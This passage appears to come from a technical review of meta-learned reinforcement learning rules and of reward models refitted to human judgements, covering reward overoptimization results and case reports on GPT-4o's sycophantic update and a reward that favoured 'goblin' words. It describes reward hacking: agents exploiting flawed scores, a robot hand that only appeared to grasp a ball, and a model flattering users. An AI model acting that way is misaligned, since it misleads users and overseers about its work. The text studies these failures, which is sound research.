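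where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions and $\alpha_y$ sets the weight on predictions. At first, the predictions have no useful effect on behaviour. The outer loop has to discover what the agent should predict and how to use the prediction, and neither is worth much without the other.

Oh and colleagues trained the rule on 15 toy environments. Ten were grid worlds, five with objects in fixed places and five with objects in random places. The other five were chains in which the first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end. Some of the chains gave random, irrelevant rewards along the way. The outer loop ran 960 lifetimes in parallel for about ten billion steps in total, which took a day on 16 cores of Google's TPU processors. Each meta-gradient covered five updates of the agent.

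Two kinds of penalties made this training stable. One kept $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$ small so that updates wouldn't be too aggressive, and the other kept the policy and the predictions from becoming too certain. The agent's learning rate was another problem. If it is too high in one environment and too low in another, the meta-gradients conflict, because the first environment needs a smaller $\hat\pi$ and the second a larger one. Oh and colleagues used a simple trial-and-error method to pick learning rates for each environment. They also restarted any lifetime whose policy had become deterministic, because a deterministic policy eventually made the meta-gradient explode.

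Removing either the penalties on predictions and targets or the choice of learning rates made training very unstable. A version given a conventional value function was stable without the penalties but learned a worse rule, so leaving more for the outer loop to discover allowed a better rule but made it harder to find.

The finished rule did better than A2C on most of the training environments. When Oh and colleagues used it to train new agents on Atari, the agents surpassed human scores on 14 of the 57 games. A2C still did better overall, though LPG was ahead on a few games, such as Tutankham. On Breakout the LPG agents learned slowly, and on Yars' Revenge they settled early on a poor policy. The transfer is impressive because the toy training environments look nothing like Atari, but the researchers did use two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, to choose the final rule and the agent's settings.

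Oh and colleagues also examined whether the 30 numbers contain something like a value function. They trained a small network to compute the true values of states from the predictions and tested it on new grid worlds. It was almost as accurate as a conventional value estimate at the discount factor in use, and it also recovered values for lower discount factors, which a single conventional estimate could not provide. The method doesn't guarantee that the predictions converge, but two different random sets of predictions converged to almost the same values when the researchers applied the rule with the policy held fixed.

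### Choosing harder training environments

Transfer to Atari improved as Oh and colleagues added training environments, and the delayed chains helped most. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of environments. Their method, GROOVE, generates grid worlds and favours those with high algorithmic regret, meaning that agents trained with the learned rule do much worse than agents trained with a reference algorithm, A2C.

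Choosing worlds by low scores alone would work poorly, because some worlds are impossible. If a solid wall blocks the goal, both agents score zero and the regret is zero. If A2C scores 0.9 and the learned rule scores 0.2, the regret is 0.7, and the rule could clearly learn something from that world. As the rule improves, the selection moves on to other worlds. Rules trained this way generalized better to unseen environments than LPG did.

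GROOVE therefore addresses the third sense of stability, transfer. Its weakness is that it depends on the reference algorithm. If both agents fail in a world, that world has zero regret even if it is solvable, so the method may give too little weight to the problems where a new algorithm would be most valuable.

### DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, introduces DiscoRL, which instead trains on many complex environments. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns with the same update rule, which is random at the start. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform, computes a meta-gradient for each, and adjusts the rule.

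The rule is a neural network called the meta-network. An independent copy of its published weights by Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, has 754,778 parameters, which is small by current standards. Each agent outputs a policy $\pi$, a prediction vector $y$ for the current state and another vector $z$ for each possible action. Neither vector has a preset meaning. The meta-network reads a stretch of experience backwards and produces targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the agent reduces the loss

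$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed}}+\sum_{u\in\{\pi,y,z\}}D(\hat u,u_\theta)\Big]$$

where $D$ measures how far the agent's output is from its target, and the sum covers the policy and both prediction vectors. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed}}$ covers two outputs whose meaning people did fix, an estimate of each action's value and a prediction of the agent's own policy. The meta-network also has a second memory, which persists from one update to the next throughout an agent's lifetime.

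Several design choices help keep this process stable. As in FRODO, the network sets targets instead of computing a loss. New agents replace old ones after 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, so the rule has to work for both beginners and experienced agents. The value estimates use a compressed scale, on which a return of 10,000 is about 12 times as large as a return of 100. In a smaller experiment that followed the DiscoRL procedure, *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) limited the size of each agent's meta-gradient and rescaled it with a separate optimizer before averaging. Without rescaling, a few environments with large gradients could dominate the rule.

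Unrolling many updates for hundreds of agents also takes a lot of memory. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues reduced the memory needed with more efficient differentiation, including recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them. They also made every part of the process deterministic, so they could restart it after a fault and reproduce a run exactly.

The researchers trained two versions of the rule, Disco57 and Disco103, and released the weights of Disco103. The table draws on the team's account and on *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a blog post summarizing the *Nature* paper.

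| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments used for discovery | 57 Atari games | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 |
| Agents in parallel | 128 | 206 |
| Computation | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86 | Similar |
| ProcGen | Above published methods, without having trained on it | Higher, but used for discovery |
| Crafter (unseen) | Competitive | Human level |
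| NetHack (unseen) | Third place on the 2021 challenge leaderboard | Higher |
| Sokoban (unseen) | Lower than Disco103 | Close to MuZero, the best published method |

The Atari figure is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Disco57 scored higher than any earlier published rule, including MuZero, which also took more computing time. But Disco57 had trained on the same 57 games, so this result shows how well a rule can specialize. The results on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack are better evidence of transfer. There, the rule stayed fixed while new agents learned each game from scratch.

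Oh, Kemaev and colleagues report that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with total experience. The comparison between the two versions is consistent with this but cannot separate the causes, because Disco103 also had more agents and almost twice as many core-hours. The best Atari rule took about 600 million steps per game to discover, equivalent to three ordinary training runs on each. That is efficient compared with years of human research, but it still adds up to about 34 billion steps, and few laboratories could afford the hardware.

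### Independent tests in 2026

Gaspard asked whether random neural networks could replace human-designed games as training environments. In each of his games, one random network computes the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and others determine the reward. He selected 16 games in which a standard algorithm could beat simple repeated actions, then used the DiscoRL procedure to train a new rule on them for about 225 million steps, less than 1% of the experience used to train Disco57. He then trained new agents on six familiar tasks with four methods. The agents were small networks that received the game's memory contents or a few numbers instead of images. The table shows average scores over five agents after 4 million steps.

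| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule on all six tasks, so an outer loop can learn something general even from artificial games. However, it did worse than DQN, a human-designed algorithm published in 2015, on all six. It was also unreliable. On Space Invaders, five agents used the same fixed rule and differed only in their random starting points. Three scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below agents with the untrained rule. Gaspard's results come from a single discovery run, so they provide little evidence about how often the procedure succeeds.

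More surprisingly, Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tasks, and on Breakout it barely improved on the untrained rule, although Breakout was one of the games used to discover it. This does not contradict the *Nature* paper, whose agents were large image-processing networks with far more experience. Gaspard also used one learning rate for all the learned rules, which may not have suited Disco103. Even so, the results show that a rule can be among the best under some conditions and still do worse than an old algorithm under others.

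*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined Disco103 in small environments where conditions could be varied one at a time. One test multiplied all rewards in Catch by a constant. Agents reached at least 80% of the best possible score with rewards from a thousand times smaller to a thousand times larger than usual. This tolerance is useful for learned rewards, because an outer loop can change a reward's scale while an agent is learning from it. But in a longer version of the game, the usable range shrank from six powers of ten to three.

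Luo also reversed the agent's controls halfway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but the difference came from how much old experience each agent kept. DQN learns from a large store of past experience, most of which was out of date after the reversal. When Luo gave DQN a store the same size as Disco103's, DQN did slightly better than Disco103, and when he emptied the store at the moment of the reversal, DQN's lead grew.

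DeepSea tests exploration by placing the only worthwhile reward at the end of a long sequence of correct moves. At a depth of 12, Disco103 solved it in 12 of 15 runs, about the same as A2C and DQN, but none of the three was reliable at greater depths. All 30 of Luo's runs on the full Atari version of Pong ended near the lowest possible score. In a check after one million steps, the first layer of the agent's network produced only zeros, so Luo treats the failure as a setup fault to diagnose before drawing conclusions about the rule.

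DiscoRL's published successes are mostly in games with a fixed list of actions. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to evolve algorithms and includes tasks with simulated robots, where actions are continuous. On 17 tasks, the evolved algorithms improved on the project's own baseline, a standard method called SAC, by a median of 39.8%. The gains were uneven, with the return more than doubling for one simulated running robot and rising by only 1.4% for another. On a task of pushing an object, the average return rose from 5 to 1,825, but with a spread of 1,875, so some runs probably failed. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out a severe lack of comparisons between different ways of learning algorithms, which makes it hard to say whether evolved code or a trained network is better.

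### A formula and a set of probes

Two attempts to understand learned rules show how much depends on the form of the rule. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, let the outer loop learn only one function within an otherwise conventional algorithm. Their agent maximizes the average of

$$r\,A-D(r,A)$$

Here $r$ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $A$ is the action's estimated advantage over the expected result. The drift function $D$ penalizes the new policy for moving too far from the old one. PPO, the most widely used algorithm of this kind, has a simple penalty that cancels any further gain once $r$ has moved about 20% in the favourable direction.

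Lu and colleagues represented $D$ as a small neural network and trained it with an evolution strategy. They required $D$ to be zero and flat at $r=1$ and never negative, conditions under which a theorem guarantees that an idealized version of the algorithm keeps improving. Since the function depends on only two numbers, they could plot it and see its whole shape. They then wrote down a formula with the same main features:

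$$D(r,A)=\begin{cases}\max\big(0,\;x-2\tanh(x/2)\big),\quad x=(r-1)A & \text{if }A\ge0\\[2pt]\max\big(0,\;x-0.6\tanh(x/0.6)\big),\quad x=A\log r & \text{if }A<0\end{cases}$$

For an action with an advantage of 1, PPO stops raising the probability once $r$ reaches 1.2. Under the new formula, the push to raise it is still at 99% of its original strength at that point, and at 79% when $r=2$. For an action with an advantage of −1, the new formula lowers the probability to about 56% of its old value, and pushes it back up if it falls below that. So the rule lets the agent raise the probability of successful actions further than PPO does, and keeps it from abandoning an action too quickly after a bad result.

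Agents trained with the formula performed well on simulated robots, including in settings the outer loop had not used. The formula worked without the network, which is strong evidence that the researchers had understood what made the learned function useful. However, the outer loop had little freedom because people had designed everything except $D$, and a function of two numbers is unusually easy to interpret.

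Nobody has extracted a comparable formula from DiscoRL. Its meta-network processes hundreds of numbers per step, and its output depends on the agent's history. The researchers instead studied the unnamed predictions and found that they often spike before important events such as large rewards, and that they contain information about how uncertain the policy will soon be. The predictions also depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate do. When the researchers altered predictions for later steps, the current targets changed considerably, so the rule bootstraps from those predictions.

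Only the last result is causal, because it comes from an intervention. The others are correlations, which show that the predictions contain information beyond an ordinary value function, but not how the rule uses each piece of it. They aren't enough to predict how a DiscoRL agent will behave in a new situation, whereas the formula of Lu and colleagues allows some prediction of this kind.

Luo notes that these analyses were of Disco57 and did not establish what the rule's long-term memory does. He tested this in Disco103 by resetting the memory to zero after every update. With the reset, agents in Catch could no longer learn from rewards much smaller than usual, and the usable range of reward scales fell from six powers of ten to three. The memory therefore helps the rule adjust to small rewards.

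Luo also gave new agents a memory from an agent that had trained on rewards a million times larger. The new agents reached an average score of 0.53 when the memory could change as usual, but only 0.02 when he restored the old memory after every update. A memory from an agent with the same reward scale gave about 0.9 either way. These tests show what one component does in a simple game, which helps diagnose failures but is far from a description of the whole rule.

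### Exploitation when the score is fixed and trusted

In nearly all of these experiments, the agent's reward, the outer objective and the reported results all come from the game's own score, so researchers have no separate measure that would show whether an agent had exploited a glitch. High scores on Atari or NetHack are therefore not evidence that agents trained with a learned update rule avoid such exploits.

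These experiments support the narrower claim that an outer loop can keep a large learned update rule useful for raising a score. Discovery would select against a rule that in effect gave agents a different reward at the expense of the score. The outer loop kept a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters useful over billions of steps, and the rule remained useful in games that were not used to discover it. This required a score that was available throughout training and that agents could not tamper with, whereas a user's approval is scarcer and less secure.

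If the score is flawed, a better rule may make matters worse, because agents that learn faster will probably also find exploits sooner. One could test this directly by training agents with Disco103 and with PPO on a reward known to be imperfect, and recording the true objective as well. A larger fall in the true objective under Disco103 at the same level of reward would mean that the rule itself favours exploitation, whereas an equal but earlier fall would mean that it only speeds exploitation up.

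A GROOVE-style adversarial search does not fill this gap either, because it finds environments in which a rule learns badly. Finding environments in which the rule effectively learns the wrong thing would require information about both the reward agents train on and the purpose that reward was meant to serve.

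## Experiments that refit the reward to human judgements during training

Outside games, most tasks have no score that an outer loop could use. People can judge an agent's behaviour instead, but an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can watch. Researchers therefore train a *reward model*, a network that predicts human judgements, and the agent learns from its predictions. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. If researchers keep refitting the network to human judgements of new behaviour, the reward changes while the agent learns from it.

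### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, because people compare clips more consistently than they score them. The reward model $r_\eta$ gives every step of a clip a number. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

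$$P_\eta(1\succ2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which works like Elo ratings in chess. Totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of about 0.73 that the person prefers the first clip. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if they chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so unexpected choices change the reward most. Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding the same constant to every step leaves the predictions unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to a fixed average and spread before the agent used them.

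This outer loop is simpler than a meta-gradient method. It fits the reward to the judgements collected so far, without calculating how a change in the reward would affect the agent or checking how well the trained agent does. The agent influences the fitted reward by producing the clips that people compare.

The reward model is therefore reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the longer answers were better in all the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. An agent trained on it could then write answers much longer than any people have judged, even where the extra length no longer helps. Training makes such failures likely because it moves the agent towards whatever the reward model rates highly, even when the rating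 is wrong.

### Pong with a fixed reward model

In the main experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the agent trains on the current reward model while people compare new clips and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The method also worked for behaviour that had no existing reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour.

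To test whether refitting mattered, Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. For this test, a program replaced the human judges and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Both versions used 700 comparisons on the robot tasks, so they differed mainly in when the program made them.

Agents trained on the early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. An untrained agent loses most points, so the early clips probably showed few won points, and the reward model learned only part of the true reward. With refitting, later clips would show a more skilled agent, and the reward model could learn the rest from them.

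Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms because these cope relatively well with a changing reward, and they adjusted the entropy bonus for the robots to keep the agents exploring. They also trained the Atari reward models on some comparisons before the agents started learning, to reduce the risk of an agent irreversibly learning a bad policy from an untrained reward. On the robot tasks, learning from the reward model was still less stable than learning from the true reward, although the average results were similar.

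### How the true score rises and then falls

Christiano and colleagues showed that a fixed reward model can fail, but not how far an agent can safely optimize one. Measuring this takes very many judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then trained an agent on a small model and used the gold model to measure the true score. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the models trained on its labels because real human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

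Gao and colleagues optimized the learned reward in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. They measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, they fitted these curves:

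| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The last two rows follow from the first. With reinforcement learning, a policy that moves about 2.7 times the distance at which performance peaks has lost everything it gained, even though its learned reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is flawed at very small distances, where its slope is infinite.

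Larger reward models were more robust. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Because $\beta$ appears in the exponent, even a small drop has a large effect. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, for instance, reducing $\beta$ by 10% moves the peak about 40% further out and raises it by about 26%.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of all sizes stayed close to chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out.

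A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy. A penalty for moving away from the original policy, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping earlier. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

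They attribute the curves to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the reward model. If half of the variation in its scores is noise, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. This noise makes progress slower than it looks but never makes the true score fall. The second kind of error, which is the main cause of the fall, occurs when the agent reaches answers unlike those in the comparisons. Neither formula shows what the agent exploits, so the curves help little in interpreting the reward.

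Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and takes how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers as the true measure of quality. The logarithmic formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

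### Four rounds of judging and retraining

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of refitting. Suppose that the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Each round contributes $\frac dk\big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\big)$, so the total is

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta\,d\log k$$

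The last term is the predicted gain from refitting. A second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, a third $0.41\,\beta d$ and a fourth $0.29\,\beta d$, so each additional round should help, but less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such an experiment with four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair. A new reward model then trained on these choices, and the policy trained for 6,000 steps using that reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Most results cover eight random seeds.

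Refitting reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence from the original policy exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large divergences, if each round restarted from the original policy. For most methods, the gains were small after three rounds, which fits the predicted pattern, although Wolf and colleagues did not test the formula itself.

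The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far. By the fourth round this meant four times as much data, so part of the benefit may come from quantity. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than first-round models trained on the same amount of data, so judging the policy's recent behaviour helped in itself. With the smaller reward models, averaging the old and new ones was not clearly better than using only the newest. With the larger ones, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling all the data.

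The starting point of the policy mattered as much as the reward.

| Start of each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original policy | Least overoptimization, with improvement in every round |
| A blend of the previous round's first and last policies | Steady improvement on average, but the worst runs never recovered |
| The previous round's last policy | Overoptimized again in round two, with an average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

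Wolf and colleagues attribute the last result to a loss of entropy. After long training, the policy put so much of its probability on a few answers that a better reward could hardly change them, as in the two-action example from the mathematical section. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped and that it responds to each new reward as it did to the first. This experiment contradicts the second assumption.

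Developers can restart a language model from its original version each time they refit the reward, but the model then loses whatever useful behaviour it learned in earlier rounds. Silver and Sutton's agent would have no such reset, so it would be closest to the version that failed.

Average scores also hide part of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards, because optimization favours the highest-scoring answers rather than typical ones. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point, and they did so fastest in the first round.

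Wolf and colleagues also consider whether repeated refitting must converge. A reward model is *performatively stable* if training an agent on it, judging the agent's new behaviour and refitting would produce the same reward model again. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. They note that this condition generally fails for PPO, their training method, so the theorem does not apply.

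### Comparisons that depend on the reward

In ordinary refitting, the outer loop treats the comparisons as given. But the reward shapes the policy, and the policy produces the behaviour that people compare. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, include this dependence in a bi-level problem:

$$\max_\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\eta)}}\big[U_\eta\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \theta^*(\eta)=\arg\max_\theta J_\eta(\theta)$$

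$$U_\eta=y\log P_\eta(\tau_0\succ\tau_1)+(1-y)\log P_\eta(\tau_1\succ\tau_0)$$

Here $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are two examples of the agent's behaviour, and $y$ is 1 if the judge prefers $\tau_0$ and 0 otherwise. $U_\eta$ measures how well the reward model predicts the judge's choice. The inner problem is to find the best policy for the reward, and that policy produces both examples. The outer gradient therefore has two parts:

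$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\eta U_\eta\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[U_\eta\sum\nabla_\eta\log\pi_{\theta^*(\eta)}(a\mid s)\Big]$$

The sum covers the actions in both examples. The first part is the usual update, which improves the predictions for the existing comparisons. The second part accounts for how a different reward would change the behaviour that the judge sees. Chakraborty and colleagues compute this second part by implicit differentiation after a limited number of policy updates. Their convergence theorem assumes that the inner problem has a single best solution.

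The experiments used simulated robot tasks, including walking, opening a door and pressing a button. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, with some mistakes and short-sighted choices added to imitate a person. Over five random seeds, the agents came close to the return of agents trained on the true reward, and needed up to 63% fewer samples than PEBBLE, an earlier method that alternates between training the agent and refitting the reward.

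Chakraborty and colleagues also looked for exploitation by watching the agents. After half a million steps, their agent opened the door, while the PEBBLE agent got stuck. This is weak evidence of exploitation, since an agent may get stuck because it hasn't yet learned the task. A stronger test would measure whether PEBBLE's learned reward was high while the door stayed closed.

The bi-level objective also has a weakness, because it measures how predictable the judgements are rather than how good the behaviour is. If an agent always does equally well, the judge has no reason to prefer either example, and even a perfect reward model scores only $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$ per comparison. If one example is enough better that the judge prefers it 95% of the time, the same model averages about −0.20. The second part of the gradient could therefore favour a reward that makes the agent inconsistent.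 The reported results show no sign of this, and the general form of PARL allows other outer objectives. But an outer loop that can influence the evidence it is fitted to has some of the freedom that Armstrong and colleagues warn about in riggable learning.

PARL is hard to apply to large networks because it uses the Hessian. Saxena and Aggarwal's *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* removes this obstacle. Their method also covers an outer loop that fits a reward model and a safety-cost model to human preferences.

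### Updating the reward model at every step

Wolf and colleagues refitted the reward only between long rounds of training, which gives the agent plenty of time to exploit each version. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, instead update the reward model at every training step of a language model that solves mathematical problems. The reward model sees the question, a correct reference answer and the language model's response. Each step has two stages:

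1. The language model writes several responses to each question, the reward model scores them, and the language model becomes more likely to write those that scored above average.
2. The reward model trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, so that it scores the correct one higher.

The correct response is one the language model has just written and a rule-based checker has accepted. A second language model then rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that 345 of the 360 test-set responses accepted by the checker, Math-Verify, were correct (96%). But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct responses (63%), because it often failed to extract answers in unusual formats. It is therefore a reliable source of correct examples, but if used as a reward it would reject many correct responses.

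The way the pairs are built probably helps against some exploits. For example, the language model might find a confident closing phrase that raises its score. If an accepted response includes the phrase and the rewritten version keeps it, the reward model learns that the phrase doesn't distinguish right from wrong. But if the checker accepts none of the responses to a question, the method has no pair to train on and skips the reward update for that question. The correction therefore stops if exploitation has completely replaced correct answers.

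Hong and colleagues report that the method reduced reward hacking compared with a fixed reward model and raised average accuracy by 0.54% on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy is a useful check because a response that only exploits the reward model's errors doesn't raise it. However, the small gain doesn't measure how much reward hacking the method prevented. The outer signal is also unusually good because mathematical problems have reference answers to check against, which advice and conversation don't.

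### Simulated judges

Most of these experiments use a simulated judge, which makes the true score measurable but the outer signal more consistent than human judgement. Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled answers without random errors, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Chakraborty and colleagues added errors, but the usual reward model has no information about what kind of errors a judge makes. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that this can lead to wrong inferences about what the judge wants.

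On most of the Atari games tested by Christiano and colleagues, people's comparisons worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer comparisons from the program. In Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. People sometimes did better than the program, as in the racing game Enduro, where they rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. This helped agents learn a task that random exploration rarely solves. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, and the test of fixed against refitted reward models used only the program's comparisons.

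Experiments with simulated judges also leave out the errors people make when judging. Gao and colleagues measured how far the reward model departs from the judge's choices, but not how far those choices depart from what people want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Refitting the reward to more comparisons of the same kind would have strengthened this behaviour, because the judges approved of it.

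Finally, an agent cannot change a simulated judge's preferences, though its behaviour affects which comparisons the judge makes. A real user may come to like flattery or rely on the agent's own account of its work. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT whose responses had become too agreeable. Gao and colleagues also say that their models were not capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

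## Case reports from the training of deployed language models

Evidence from real users comes mainly from the companies that train language models for the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, have published accounts of models that exploited a reward or a test. In these accounts, people do the outer loop's work by hand when they notice that a model exploits its reward, change the reward and train again. None of the accounts describes a deployed system in which an automated outer loop adjusts the reward, but companies disclose only part of how they train their models, so one of them may be using such a system.

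### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on several rewards at once. These rewards reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI chooses their relative weights. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also involved memory and fresher data. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a pattern known as sycophancy.

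OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, for example, that the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and that two changes each shift the comparison 0.2 points towards flattery. The honest answer still scores 0.1 points higher with either change alone, but it scores 0.1 points lower with both, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

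The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results with users. That trial was poorly suited to finding the fault, because OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and the new reward was based on those same ratings.

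The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, four days after the rollout began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI acted within days, which gives some support to Silver and Sutton's claim that people can correct a reward step by step. But the reward that caused trouble was user feedback, which Silver and Sutton's proposal makes the top-level goal, and the correction depended on staff willing to overrule that feedback. OpenAI also went back to an old model instead of repairing the new one, an option that Silver and Sutton's continuously learning assistant would lack.

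In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A longer horizon would count users who later regret taking bad advice. But experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that it could also favour a model that makes its users easier to please.

Neither account gives the reward weights or a measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report training the same model with and without the thumbs reward, which would test the explanation directly.

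### A reward that favoured goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second case, which took much longer to correct. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. It found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 used such words even more often.

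OpenAI then found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model. These users received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response as they were for other users. To find the cause, the company compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words.

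OpenAI could interpret this reward by comparing its scores for pairs of answers, without reading any network weights. But the comparison worked because the investigators already knew which words to look for. A fault without such an obvious marker would be much harder to find this way.

The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when the model's own answers were used as examples in later training. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, and it also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes did not remove what models had already learned from the reward. GPT-5.5, which was already in training by then, mentioned goblins even more often although it never offered the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI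 had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool.

### Exploited graders in evaluations

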